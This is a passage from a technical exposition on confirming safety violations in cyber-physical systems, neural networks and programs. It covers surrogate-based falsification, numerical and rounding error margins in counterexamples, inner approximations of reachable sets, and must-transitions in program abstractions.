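| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 25.18 | 30.90 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 40.66 | 29.37 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 8.53 | 9.64 |

A few hard problems dominate these averages. On the Wide network, for example, the median was 4 branches with the new rule and 5 with BaBSR, so the new rule was slightly better on a typical problem but much worse on the hardest ones.

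Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that nearly all of the drop from 1,699 branches to 8 on the Deep network came from parts of the rule other than the spurious candidate. When they measured each neuron's error at the centre of the input region instead of at the candidate, the rule still needed only 11 branches. The candidate mattered more on the Wide network, where using the centre raised the average from 52,884 branches to 79,847, but BaBSR, which doesn't use spurious candidates, needed fewer than either.

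### Searching for a violation directly

Many falsification tools, which only look for violations, give each simulated run a robustness value that is negative if the run breaks the specification. For example, if an aircraft must stay above altitude 0, the robustness is the lowest altitude of the run. An optimiser can then look for starting states and inputs that lower this value.

Simulations can be slow, so Kundu and colleagues train a faster approximation of the system, called a surrogate, on simulated runs. One version of their tool, FlexiFal, uses a neural network that predicts the system's state at a given time from its initial state and inputs. The tool searches this network for an input that leads to the unsafe set, using either a network verifier or an adversarial attack, an algorithm that adjusts an input to cause a wrong output. It then simulates the candidate in the actual model.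 If the simulated run doesn't reach the unsafe set, the tool excludes that candidate and searches again.

This exclusion is much weaker than a CEGAR refinement because it removes only a single point from a continuous range, so the next candidate could be almost identical. It was often enough in the experiments, where successful runs needed at most nine exclusions. But excluding a point doesn't make the surrogate more accurate or prove anything about nearby points.

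The other version of FlexiFal uses a decision tree, which predicts a run's robustness by applying threshold tests to its start and inputs. The tool simulates random runs from the region where the tree predicts a violation or, if it predicts no violation, from the region with the lowest predicted robustness. A violation counts only if it occurs in one of these simulations. If no violation occurs, the tool adds the new runs to its data and retrains the tree.

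Kundu and colleagues tried both versions on 37 problems, with ten attempts at each and a limit of one hour. The decision tree version found violations in 33 problems, and the neural network version found them in 14 of the 24 it could attempt. The network version can't handle the other 13, whose specifications involve more than avoiding a region, so comparing the totals slightly exaggerates the difference.

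The results also show that a failed search is weak evidence that no violation exists. In one problem, a line of cars must keep its order without colliding. Random simulations found no violation, but the decision tree found one in each of ten attempts, taking about 1.5 seconds on average. In another problem with a line of cars, both the random simulations and the decision tree failed to find a violation, but a different falsification tool in the same comparison found one in all ten of its attempts.

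The time needed to check a candidate varies widely. For one problem with two water tanks, an attack on the neural network took about 997 seconds to find a valid candidate, and checking it in the real model took a quarter of a second. For a line of cars, the attack took 0.11 seconds and the check took 23.5 seconds. Replay still takes little computation compared with a proof of safety, but it can account for most of the running time when the simulator is slow and the surrogate is fast.

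Some models allow several behaviours from the same start and input, such as switching modes at once or waiting. Kundu and colleagues always simulate the immediate switch. Because the original model allows that switch, any violation found this way is real. If the simulation finds no violation, the runs in which the system waits are still unchecked.

### How far inside the unsafe set a hit must be

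A simulator usually only approximates a run. Kundu and colleagues use numerical solvers that advance the equations in small time steps, and each step can add an error. Their tool accepts a candidate when the simulated run touches the unsafe set, but the true run might pass just outside it.

Suppose x starts at 1 and follows ẋ = −x for one unit of time, and the unsafe set is x ≤ 0.36. Euler's method, the simplest solver, uses the rate of change at the start of each step for the whole step. With steps of 0.1, it multiplies x by 0.9 ten times and ends at about 0.349, inside the unsafe set. The exact final value is e⁻¹, about 0.368, so the system is safe. With steps of 0.001, Euler's method ends at about 0.3677 and the false hit disappears.

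Comparing the depth of the hit with a bound on the error can rule out such mistakes. The depth is the distance from the simulated state to the nearest state outside the unsafe set. If it is greater than a proven bound on the distance between the simulated and true states, the true state must be unsafe too.

- **A hit at depth 0.03 with an error bound of 0.01 is proof.** The true state is still at least 0.02 inside the unsafe set.
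- **A hit at depth 0.005 with the same bound is not proof.** The true state could be 0.005 outside.

In the Euler example with steps of 0.1, each step adds an error of at most 0.005 and later steps don't magnify earlier errors, so the total error after ten steps is at most 0.05. The simulated state is only about 0.011 inside the unsafe set, so the rule correctly rejects it.

For thin unsafe sets, the error bound may have to be very small. In one of the oscillator problems that Kundu and colleagues use, the unsafe values of one variable run from 0.13485 to 0.15. Every value in this range is within about 0.0076 of the nearest end, so a simulator with an error bound of 0.01 could never prove a violation.

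A solver's "tolerance" setting is usually not a suitable ε, because it normally limits the estimated error of each step, while the rule needs a proven bound on the total error. A validated solver provides this bound by computing a small box that contains the true state at each time. If the whole box lies inside the unsafe set at some time, the run is proven to reach that set. The same test proves arrival at a goal with an outer approximation, but here it is applied to a single start and a single input. An inner approximation extends this proof from one run to a whole set of reachable states.

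When a hit is too shallow, the engineer can reduce the error or look for a deeper hit. A falsification tool can find deeper hits by continuing to search after the first negative robustness value. If the specification limits a single variable, the robustness value gives the depth, and the tool can require it to be below −ε instead of below 0. The extra search may take little time. For a model of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, FlexiFal found one violation in 513 seconds and 50 in 650 seconds, which would let an engineer choose the deepest. Goyal and colleagues note that verification tools typically return only one counterexample. SpaceEx, for example, returns the one with the earliest violation, and a run that has only just entered the unsafe set is often close to its edge.

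In a hybrid system, an error can also send the run into the wrong mode, so the replay needs a margin at every condition along the way, not just at the end. Bogomolov and colleagues accept a spliced run if the total gap, plus any penalties for breaking the rules of the path, is at most 10⁻⁶. They also accept points less than 10⁻³ outside their mode's permitted region. These tolerances make the search practical, but a rigorous check would require the pieces to join exactly and each point to be inside its region by more than the error.

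The engineer can remove the gaps by computing one continuous run from the spliced run's starting point and switching times. If a mode change happens on a line or surface, no point can lie inside it with a margin for error. The engineer then only needs to prove that the run passes from one side to the other, since a continuous run must cross it to do so.

Bogomolov and colleagues check the permitted region only at selected times, so a run could leave the region and return between two checks. If the state moves at speed 2 at most and the checks are 0.01 time units apart, the state is never more than 0.01 from the nearest checked point. Each checked point must therefore lie inside the region, at a distance of at least 0.01 plus the simulation error from its boundary. Gaps between checks don't matter for the unsafe set, because a single proven visit is enough.

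### Rounding in neural networks

Rounding also affects neural networks, even though evaluating one doesn't involve time steps. Because computers round the numbers, adding the same terms in a different order can give a different result. In ordinary single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, because the nearest representable numbers are 8 apart. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips and processors may add the terms of a network in different orders, so a margin very close to 0 can be positive on one machine and negative on another.

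This problem has come up in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. *VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) states that a tool that claims a violation must supply a witness, so that the organisers can settle disagreements between tools. A year later, in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some witnesses were valid counterexamples on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore decided to report two sets of results, one checked with zero tolerance and one with a small tolerance.

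The tolerance is reasonable for a competition, because a tool shouldn't lose points when another machine rounds the last digit differently. But a counterexample that passes only with the tolerance is too weak to prove a violation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of the latest edition ran all the tools on standard cloud hardware. This makes the tools easier to compare, but the chip in a finished product may still round differently.

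How to check a counterexample depends on which network the claim is about. If the claim is about the program in the product, the engineer should run that program on the product's hardware with the candidate input. No margin for rounding error is needed, because the product will use the rounded result. The answer applies only to that software and hardware, and only if the program gives the same result every time.

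If the claim is about the network as a mathematical function, the violation must be larger than the possible rounding error. If the error is at most 0.001, a margin of −0.02 is proof, but a margin of −0.0005 is not. For a ReLU network, the engineer can also avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, because the stored weights are fractions and the network only adds, multiplies and replaces negative numbers with 0. This is slow, but the engineer only has to check one input.

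### When the model or the specification is wrong

Even an exact replay proves only that the model can fail, not that the real system can. Kundu and colleagues note that accurate equations may not be practical for complicated systems such as autonomous vehicles, so their method needs only a program that can produce runs. In their experiments, however, that program is itself a simulation. Bogomolov and colleagues note that counterexamples help designers find modelling mistakes as well as design faults. For example, a replay in which a drone falls through the floor probably indicates a mistake in the model.

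If the engineer has a reliable limit on how far the machine can deviate from the model during the run, they can add it to the numerical error. For a hit at depth 0.03 with a numerical error of 0.01, a limit of 0.015 means the machine still gets at least 0.005 inside the unsafe set. With a limit of 0.05, the hit no longer proves that the machine reaches the unsafe set. Such limits usually come from measurements, so the conclusion depends on how reliable those measurements are.

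The specification can be wrong too. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues observe in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that an expert may not regard a verifier's counterexample as a violation. For example, a specification might require that small changes to a picture of a 7 never change the label. If one of those changes makes the picture look like a 1 even to a person, a network that labels it 1 violates the specification, although its answer is sensible. No numerical check will reveal this, so someone who understands the task has to look at the input.

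Where it is safe, engineers can also repeat the run on the real machine. If the machine fails in the same way, that failure is confirmed regardless of the model's accuracy. A test without a failure doesn't rule out the danger, because the witness may depend on a gust of wind at a particular moment, which a test on a calm day won't reproduce.

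## Confirming an alarm with an inner approximation

A replay checks one run at a time, so it misses a real violation if nobody tries the right starting state and inputs. An inner approximation contains many reachable states at once, and if any of them is unsafe, the alarm is real. For linear systems, a program can refine the inner and outer approximations to any accuracy it needs, until one of them shows whether the system is safe. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that does this without manual tuning.

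The procedure applies to systems of the form ẋ = Ax + Bu + p, where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, u is the uncertain input, A and B are fixed matrices, and p is a fixed vector. The starting states and the inputs can vary within given sets. The program repeats four steps:

1. Compute an outer set in which every state is within a known distance ε of a reachable state.
2. Subtract a ball of radius ε from the outer set, which leaves an inner set.
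3. Compare both sets with the unsafe set. If the outer set misses it, the system is safe. If the inner set overlaps it, the system is unsafe.
4. If neither is the case, choose a smaller ε and start again.

The subtraction in step 2 is the Minkowski difference, which keeps a point only if the whole ball around it lies inside the outer set. For an interval on the number line, this trims ε from each end.

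Suppose the first round uses ε = 0.1 and returns the outer set [0, 1]. The inner set is then [0.1, 0.9]. If values from 0.88 upward are unsafe, the alarm is real, because the system can reach everything between 0.88 and 0.9. If values from 0.95 upward are unsafe, the program needs another round, because the outer set overlaps the unsafe set but the inner set doesn't. A second round with ε = 0.02 might return the outer set [0.05, 0.93]. This stays below 0.95, so the system is safe and the alarm was spurious.

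### When the loop never ends

The earlier x − x² example showed that refinement may never prove a system safe if the limit equals the true maximum. The loop can also fail to prove such a system unsafe. Suppose the reachable set is [0.06, 0.92] and values from 0.92 upward are unsafe. The upper end of the inner set normally stays slightly below 0.92, so the program never confirms the violation.

In this example, the loop ends if there is any distance between the limit and the true maximum, because the program is certain to reach a verdict once ε is smaller than that distance. Wetzlinger and colleagues estimate the first ε from simulations and each later one from the distances between the computed sets and the unsafe set. They also keep each new ε between a tenth and nine tenths of the old one, so an ε that starts at 0.1 falls below 0.001 after at most 44 rounds. The later rounds take more computation,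 since each halving of ε can double the number of time steps, according to Wetzlinger. Going from 0.1 to 0.001 could take about a hundred times as many steps.

This explains the phrase "decidable cases", which Wetzlinger and colleagues use for a later version of the loop. Whether a case is decidable depends on the margin of the particular problem, not on the class of system. Wetzlinger writes that the method can settle any safety specification that doesn't require the exact reachable set. It is generally impossible to tell in advance whether a problem has a margin, because that would require knowing the true maximum.

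An engineer who stops an undecided loop still has a bound on how far the true maximum is from the limit. If the loop has reached ε = 0.001, that distance is at most 0.001. For many machines, a margin that small is a reason to change the design, whether or not the maximum exceeds the limit.

### Why the subtraction leaves only reachable states

Let R be the reachable set, O the outer set, and B the ball of radius ε around the origin. The Minkowski sum R ⊕ B contains every point within ε of R, so step 1 guarantees that O ⊆ R ⊕ B. Let s be a point that remains after the subtraction. The ball of radius ε around s then lies in O, and therefore in R ⊕ B.

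Suppose that s is not reachable. If R is convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and R contains its boundary, then there is a direction in which s lies further out than every point of R. The point at distance ε from s in that direction is in the ball around s, but it is more than ε away from every point of R, so it can't be in R ⊕ B. This is a contradiction, so s must be reachable.

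The proof uses convexity to find the direction, and without convexity the result can be false. Suppose the reachable set R consists of two pieces, [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1]. With ε = 0.1, [−0.1, 1.1] is a valid outer set because each of its points is within 0.1 of one of the pieces. Subtracting 0.1 from each end leaves [0, 1], which contains 0.5, a point the system can't reach. In general, the subtraction may fill any gap or notch too narrow for a ball of radius ε to enter without touching R.

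At any single moment, the reachable set of a linear system is convex if the starting states and inputs come from convex sets. Averaging the starting states and inputs of two runs gives a third run that always stays halfway between them, and other weighted averages work the same way. The set for a whole time step is a union of the sets at different moments, and Wetzlinger and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that it is generally not convex. They do not mention the convexity condition where they introduce the subtraction in 2022, so an engineer who applies it to a set for a time span has to rule out gaps in that set separately.

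### Where the error bound comes from

Most reachability tools compute an outer set but not how much surplus it contains. Wetzlinger and colleagues derive a formula for each source of error, and they represent the outer sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point obtained by multiplying each generator by a number between −1 and 1 and adding the products to the centre. A parallelogram, for example, is a zonotope with two generators.

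The errors come from three simplifications:

- The true paths curve during a time step. The program connects their start and end positions with straight lines and then enlarges the result to cover the curves. This affects only the current step.
- The input can change during a step, so the program encloses all its possible effects. Part of this error carries over to later steps and adds up.
- Each step adds generators to the zonotope. To save time, the program replaces many small generators with a box, and this error adds up too.

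The program gives each kind of error a share of ε and shortens the time step until each error fits within its share. This works even for the input errors that add up from step to step. Halving the time step cuts the error that each step passes on to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total falls by about half. The program can avoid the error from the boxes by keeping all the generators. It can therefore reach any positive ε in finite time.

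Wetzlinger and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit whose two state variables are the voltage at a capacitor and the current through a coil. For two seconds of simulated time, the computation took 0.26 seconds with ε = 0.04 and 0.55 seconds with ε = 0.01.

### Subtracting in many dimensions

No simple formula exists for subtracting a ball from a zonotope, so the program encloses the ball in a shape with flat sides and subtracts that shape instead. The result is still a correct inner approximation because the larger shape removes more of the outer set than the ball would.

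Subtracting a flat-sided shape requires checking only its corners. A point s remains if adding each corner to it gives a point in the zonotope, because the zonotope is convex and therefore contains the rest of the shifted shape. Wetzlinger and colleagues use the many-dimensional version of a diamond, which has 2n corners in n dimensions, instead of the more obvious box, which has 2ⁿ. With 100 variables, this means 200 corners instead of about 10³⁰. However, each corner of the diamond lies √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is ten times as far for 100 variables, so the program has to compute the outer set √n times more accurately to keep the inner set within the intended distance of the reachable set.

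The final check, whether the inner set overlaps the unsafe set, is also slow. Wetzlinger reports that its running time grows with the seventh power of the number of variables, compared with the third power for computing the outer set. He proposes leaving the outer set as it is and shrinking the unsafe set by ε instead. If the two still overlap, the system is unsafe. This would reduce the growth to about the fourth power.

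The reason is the same as for the depth of a hit in a replay. Let p be a point that the outer set shares with the shrunken unsafe set. Some reachable state is within ε of p, and every state within ε of p is unsafe, so the reachable state is unsafe. In the earlier example with ε = 0.1, the unsafe set from 0.88 upward shrinks to 0.98 upward, which overlaps the outer set [0, 1] and confirms the alarm. The unsafe set from 0.95 upward shrinks to 1.05 upward, which does not overlap [0, 1], so that case remains undecided.

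This argument doesn't use convexity, so it also works for a set that covers a time span. But the engineer learns only that some reachable state is unsafe and doesn't get a set of such states. An unsafe set thinner than 2ε also disappears when the program shrinks it.

### Bounds in one direction, with a counterexample

In 2023, Wetzlinger and colleagues published a faster version that doesn't need to build the sets. It uses the support function, which measures how far a set S extends in a direction ℓ:

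ρ(S, ℓ) = max { ℓ · x : x ∈ S }.

Suppose a state is unsafe if ℓ · x is greater than a limit f. The program then needs only an upper and a lower bound on ρ(R, ℓ). If the upper bound is at most f, the system is safe. If the lower bound is greater than f, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the program shortens the time step, which brings both bounds closer to the true value.

The upper bound allows for curved paths and changing inputs. For the lower bound, the program considers only the start and end of each time step and holds the input constant in between. A constant input is one of the allowed inputs, so the system can actually reach the lower bound.

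Suppose a trolley starts at a position between 0 and 1 with a speed between 0 and 0.5. Its acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1, and it is unsafe if its position after one second is greater than 1.9. The final position is the starting position plus the starting speed plus the effect of the acceleration. The program finds that the sum of starting position and speed is largest at position 1 and speed 0.5. Accelerating always increases the final position, so the program uses an acceleration of 1 throughout, which adds 0.5. The lower bound on the largest final position is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is greater than 1.9, so the trolley can end up in an unsafe position.

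The program has already found a counterexample here, because it has identified the starting state and input that give the value 2. For larger systems, it carries the direction ℓ backward through time, multiplying it at each step by the transpose of the matrix that moves the state forward. This gives the starting state and inputs that push the system furthest toward the limit. An engineer can simulate them as a single run, with the usual checks for rounding error. The subtraction method gives a set of unsafe states but no run that leads to them, and Wetzlinger and colleagues suggest adding a separate search to find one.

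Carrying one vector backward also takes less work than moving a whole set forward. When the program can prepare certain sets in advance, the time per step grows with the square of the number of variables instead of the cube.

Wetzlinger and colleagues write that the program checks both bounds, but their pseudocode checks the lower bound only if the upper bound is at most f. The lower bound can't be greater than f in that case, so an implementation that copies the pseudocode exactly would never report a violation.

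To get an inner set, the program must take the furthest point in each direction and join these points. Another easy mistake is to build the set directly from the lower bounds. For a disc of radius 1, the support function is 1 to the right, left, up and down. The points that satisfy all four limits form a square whose corners are outside the disc, while joining the four furthest points gives a diamond inside it. Joining the points relies on convexity again, so it works for a single moment but not for a time span.

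Some unsafe sets, such as a box around an obstacle, have more than one flat side. For these, Wetzlinger and colleagues use the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm, which checks whether two convex objects touch by trying one direction after another. If a gap separates the reachable set from the unsafe set in some direction, the system avoids the unsafe set at that moment. If a weighted average of the reachable states found so far lies in the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. Because the system is linear, averaging the initial states and inputs of the runs that led to those states, with the same weights, gives a single run that ends in the unsafe set.

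### Sizes and times

Wetzlinger and colleagues tested both versions on problems from ARCH, an annual competition for reachability tools. The problems model heat spreading through a solid, a vibrating beam, an eight-storey hospital building, and a module of the International Space Station. The last column of the table shows the fastest of four other tools, with times from the competition's 2021 report.

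| Problem | Variables | Verdict | Subtraction (2022) | Support function (2023) | Fastest other tool (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, small | 125 | Safe | 2.2 s | 0.17 s | 0.13 s |
| Heat, large | 1,000 | Safe | 59 s | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Beam, no varying input | 201 | Safe | 28 s | 0.11 s | 1.4 s |
| Beam, one varying input | 200 | Safe | 144 s | 0.27 s | 12 s |
| Building, no varying input | 49 | Safe | 1.7 s | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
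| Building, one varying input | 48 | Safe | 2.1 s | 0.09 s | 0.01 s |
| Space station, no varying input | 273 | Safe | 4.3 s | 0.11 s | 1.3 s |
| Space station, no varying input | 273 | Unsafe | 10 s | 0.16 s | 0.07 s |
| Space station, three varying inputs | 270 | Safe | 75 s | 0.49 s | 10 s |
| Space station, three varying inputs | 270 | Unsafe | 191 s | 0.16 s | 10 s |

The support-function version was faster than all four other tools on six of the ten problems, although experts had tuned those tools by hand. It also solved two larger versions of the beam problem, each with about 2,000 variables, in 28 and 49 seconds.

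The two unsafe rows compare different tasks. Wetzlinger and colleagues point out that the other tools only test whether they fail to prove safety, which is much easier than proving a violation. Those tools therefore only raise an alarm, which the two newer methods confirm. With subtraction, confirming the alarm for the space station with three inputs took more than twice as long as proving the safe version. With support functions it took a third of the time, partly because the program can stop at the first violation it finds.

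In a more realistic test, a quadcopter follows a planned path through a 15-metre tunnel full of obstacles. Wetzlinger and colleagues proved the flight safe in 0.51 seconds. When they doubled the disturbance, the program took 2.9 seconds to find a run that violates the specification. In a second scenario, where the quadcopter had to avoid a moving person, the safe case took 0.94 seconds and the unsafe one took 0.64 seconds. These results apply to a simplified model that treats the quadcopter's motion as linear.

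### Existence proofs for nonlinear systems

The loop doesn't carry over directly to nonlinear systems. As Wetzlinger explains, the error in each future step depends on how large the reachable set is by then and on how the program approximates the equations there. The program can't plan these errors in advance, so it doesn't have the known ε it needs to subtract a ball. To get arbitrarily close to the reachable set, it would also have to split the starting states into small pieces.

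Other methods prove that a suitable start must exist without finding it. The simplest uses the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function on an interval takes every value between any two of its values. This can settle the earlier case, where the unsafe band ran from about 0.135 to 0.15. That band is too thin for a single simulated run with an error of up to 0.01 to prove a violation, but two runs can. Suppose the simulated run from start A ends at 0.12 and the one from start B ends at 0.17. The true final value is then at most 0.13 from A and at least 0.16 from B. If the allowed starts include a continuous path from A to B, and the final value depends continuously on the start, then some start on the path leads to exactly 0.14, which is in the unsafe band.

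With two variables, two runs are no longer enough, because the path between their final states can go around the target. The Poincaré–Miranda theorem gives a test for a rectangle of starting states. Suppose the first coordinate of the final state is at or below its target value everywhere on the left side and at or above it everywhere on the right side. If the second coordinate meets the same condition on the bottom and top sides, some starting state in the rectangle reaches the target exactly.

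For example, let the starting states be all pairs (a, b) with both numbers between −1 and 1, and let the final state be (a + 0.2b², b + 0.3a). The first coordinate of the final state is between −1 and −0.8 when a = −1, and between 1 and 1.2 when a = 1. The second coordinate is between −1.3 and −0.7 when b = −1, and between 0.7 and 1.3 when b = 1. The system can therefore reach every state whose first coordinate is between −0.8 and 1 and whose second is between −0.7 and 0.7. This box is an inner approximation, although the program only had to compute outer approximations for the four sides of the starting square.

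A bound on the slope gives a similar proof for one variable. If a function f has a slope of at least m, with m above 0, on an interval that extends a distance r on either side of c, then f is at least f(c) + mr at the right end and at most f(c) − mr at the left end, so it takes every value within mr of f(c). For x − x² on [0, 0.4], the slope is at least 0.2 and the value at the centre is 0.16, so the inner range is [0.12, 0.2]. The true range is [0, 0.24]. On [0, 1], the slope changes sign, so the method proves only that the function reaches its value at the centre, 0.25.

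Chen and colleagues describe an early method by Goubault's group as first-order, meaning it uses slopes in roughly this way. Goubault and Putot's work on the cannon and the drone belongs to the same line of research. A certificate that covers each variable separately may not prove that the system can reach every combination of their values. If the final state is (s, s) for a start s between 0 and 1, each coordinate covers the whole range from 0 to 1, but the system can't reach (0, 1). The extra proof can also take far longer to compute than the outer sets, as it did for the drone.

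### Using the boundary of the reachable set

In 2014, Chen and colleagues used a different existence argument. If a connected set contains at least one reachable state and doesn't touch the boundary of the reachable set, all its states are reachable, because a connected set can't lie partly inside and partly outside a region without touching the region's boundary.

To find such a set, their program uses Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval containing its error. It first computes Taylor models that carry starting states forward in time, then reuses most of this work to get ones that carry a final state back to its start. A state is reachable if its backward run ends in the set of allowed starts, so the program can turn each condition on the start into a condition on the final state.

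Each new condition has a small error range. Using the least favourable error in that range gives a stricter condition that no state on the boundary satisfies. The bounds hold for all reachable states, but an unreachable state elsewhere might also satisfy the condition. The program must therefore also prove that the candidate set is connected and that it contains a reachable state.

For the first proof, it looks for a star point, which is a point that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays inside the set. For the second, it traces this point backward and checks that the whole result, including the error, lies within the allowed starting states.

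Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on a jet-engine model with two variables. The starting states form a small triangle, and the program takes the point (0.95, 0.95) near its centre. After 0.04 time units, it reaches about (0.829, 1.017). A solver confirms that this new point is a star point, and the backward calculation leads into the triangle. At this early time, the conditions for the inner and outer sets differ by less than 0.000003.

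The gap between the inner and outer sets grows over longer times. Chen and colleagues tested nine systems with two to seven variables, some of them chaotic, in 14 settings and with two shapes of start set. The program found an inner set in 26 of the 28 runs, which took between 16 and 632 seconds. To measure quality, they divided the width of the inner set by the width of the outer set along each axis and reported the smallest ratio. This ratio was about 0.8 for the jet engine after 4 time units. For the chaotic Lorenz system, it fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 when they extended the time from 0.5 to 0.6. For the Rössler attractor, also chaotic, the program succeeded up to time 1.5 and failed at 1.6 with both shapes.

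These ratios can make the inner sets sound larger than they are. For the seven-variable system, the smallest ratio with one of the shapes was about 0.25. If all seven ratios were that low and the two sets had similar shapes, the inner set would have only about 0.006% of the outer set's volume. It could easily miss a small unsafe region that the system can reach.

A related method by Xue and She encloses the boundary of the reachable set directly. According to Chen and colleagues, the boundary often has a complicated shape, so this method has to divide the state space into many small pieces. Their method avoids most of that work but has to prove connectedness, which can also be hard. Kochdumper and Althoff instead extract non-convex inner sets from outer sets they have already computed.

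The systems that Chen and colleagues study have no inputs, so each initial state leads to exactly one final state. To confirm an alarm in a system with inputs, an engineer can choose one allowed input signal and keep it fixed. Every state reached this way is also reachable in the original system, but the inner approximation will miss violations that need a different input.

### When the inner set is empty

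Subtraction can remove the whole outer set. If the outer set is [0.4, 0.55] and ε is 0.1, nothing remains, because no point is at least 0.1 from both ends. A smaller ε usually solves this.

This inner approximation can't confirm an alarm if some variables have the same value in every run. Wetzlinger and colleagues met this problem with a car that follows a planned path among six other vehicles. The planned path is part of the state and has no uncertainty, so the reachable set is flat in some directions. A ball has thickness in every direction, so the inner set is empty for every ε. The program still proved the car safe in 64 seconds, because that requires only the outer set. If the car had been unsafe, the loop could never have proved it. Wetzlinger and colleagues recommend recognising such systems in advance and searching for a violating run instead.

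The support-function version avoids this problem because a single reachable state beyond the limit is enough. The quadcopter's state also includes a planned path without uncertainty, and the program still found violations in both unsafe scenarios. Shrinking the unsafe set can also help if it is thick enough in every direction.

An inner set can also be empty because the claim is too strong. In the earlier system with x₁ = x₀ + w + u, the disturbance w can move the state twice as far as the control u. From a fixed start, the system can reach many values, but the control can't guarantee any particular one because it is too weak to cancel the whole disturbance. The exact set of values it can guarantee is empty, so more computing time won't find any.

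An empty inner set doesn't show whether the system is safe. It contains no unsafe states and fits inside every safe region, so it passes both tests automatically. A program should therefore report that the inner set is empty rather than that it found no unsafe states.

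## Real errors in programs and finite abstractions

Programs move between separate states, so methods that rely on continuity don't apply to them. A verifier can instead confirm that an alarm is a real error by proving more about the steps of its abstraction. In CEGAR, an unsafe abstract path may not correspond to any real run. But if some of its transitions guarantee more than the existence of one concrete step, the path can prove that a real run exists before anyone has found it.

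### Three kinds of transition

Let A and B be abstract states, each standing for a non-empty set of concrete states, and write s → t if the system can step from s to t. The transition from A to B can be one or more of the following:

- a *may* transition, if some s in A and some t in B satisfy s → t
- a *forward must* transition, if every s in A has some t in B with s → t
- a *backward must* transition, if every t in B has some s in A with s → t

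Every must transition is also a may transition. Older frameworks had only may transitions and forward must transitions. Ball added backward must transitions in *A Theory of Predicate-Complete Test Coverage and Generation*. He writes the forward ones as must+ and the backward ones as must−.

Suppose a system steps from x to x + 2, and A = {0, 1, 2}. From A, the system really reaches 2, 3 and 4. The table compares four possible targets. Abstract states normally don't overlap, so these targets would belong to different abstractions.

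| Target B | May | Forward must | Backward must |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 5} | Yes | No, 0 leads to 2 | No, 5 comes from 3 |
| {3, 4} | Yes | No, 0 leads to 2 | Yes |
| {2, …, 6} | Yes | Yes | No, 6 comes from 4 |
| {2, 3, 4} | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A forward must transition from A to B requires each state in A to have at least one step into B, but other steps from the same state may lead elsewhere. Despite the word "must", the states in A are therefore may-predecessors of B, and they are sure to be must-predecessors only if the system is deterministic.

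For programs, a theorem prover can find the transitions. Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, in *Abstraction for Falsification*, give the example of the statement x := x − 3 in an abstraction that records only whether the integer x is greater than 6. Consider the transition from "x > 6" to "x > 6":

- For a forward must transition, x > 6 would have to guarantee x > 9 before the statement, because only those values are still above 6 afterwards. This fails for 7, 8 and 9.
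- For a backward must transition, every result above 6 has to come from a value above 6. A result y comes from y + 3, so this holds.

No algorithm can find the most precise transitions for every program. If the prover can't establish a must transition, the verifier can record a may transition instead. This may shrink the inner approximation, but it can't add an unreachable state.

Ball and colleagues argue that the backward kind suits the search for errors, because an abstract state only needs to contain one concrete state with the error.

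### Which abstract paths contain a real run

Suppose every concrete state in the first abstract state is an allowed start. If the path consists of any number of backward must transitions, then at most one may transition, then any number of forward must transitions, at least one real run follows it. Ball proves this in three steps:

1. **Backward must transitions keep every state reachable.** All states in the first abstract state are reachable because they are starts. If all states in A are reachable and the transition from A to B is backward must, each state in B has a reachable predecessor, so it is reachable too.
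2. **A may transition leaves at least one reachable state.** Some s in A steps to some t in B. Since all of A is reachable, s is reachable, and so is t.
3. **Forward must transitions keep at least one state reachable.** The reachable state in B has a step into the next abstract state, and so on to the end of the path.

For example, in the system x → x + 2, the path {0, 1, 2} → {3, 4} → {5, …, 9} has a backward must transition followed by a forward one, and 1, 3, 5 is a real run along it.

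The order of the transitions matters. The path {0, 1, 2} → {2, …, 6} → {7, 8} has a forward must transition followed by a backward one. The second is a backward must transition because 7 comes from 5 and 8 from 6. But the system never completes this path, because it can only be in 2, 3 or 4 after one step and in 4, 5 or 6 after two. A path of two may transitions can also fail. In {0, 1, 2} → {4, 5} → {7, 8}, the system can only enter {4, 5} by moving from 2 to 4, and 4 leads to 6, which is outside {7, 8}.

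Without the condition on the starts, the rule can fail. If the only allowed start is 0, the transition from {0, 1, 2} to {3, 4} is still backward must, but the real system goes from 0 to 2. Ball's definition counts an abstract state as initial if it contains at least one allowed start, which isn't enough for the first step of his proof. If only some of the states in the first abstract state are allowed starts, the rule still works for paths with only forward must transitions.

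The rule can also miss real runs. Ball and colleagues consider a program that adds 3 to x if x is below 6, then subtracts 3 if the result is above 7. Starting from 5, x becomes 8 and then 5 again. In an abstraction with the conditions x < 6 and x > 7, this run goes from "x < 6" to "x > 7" and back. Both transitions are only may transitions, so the rule doesn't apply.

Their solution attaches a condition to each transition. The addition is a backward must transition for target states below 9, because each such state comes from a value below 6. The subtraction is a forward must transition for source states below 9, because each such state leads to a value below 6. The number 8 is greater than 7 and meets both conditions, so a real run exists. Each condition applies to a single transition and leaves the abstract states intact, whereas a CEGAR refinement would split them.

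In *Tri-Modal Under-Approximation for Test Generation*, Bride, Julliand and Masson (2015) use Ball's rule to choose abstract paths that testers can turn into real executions. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* compares the must transitions with another way to compute an inner approximation of a program's behaviour, and gives examples where each proves something that the other misses.

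### A missing array check

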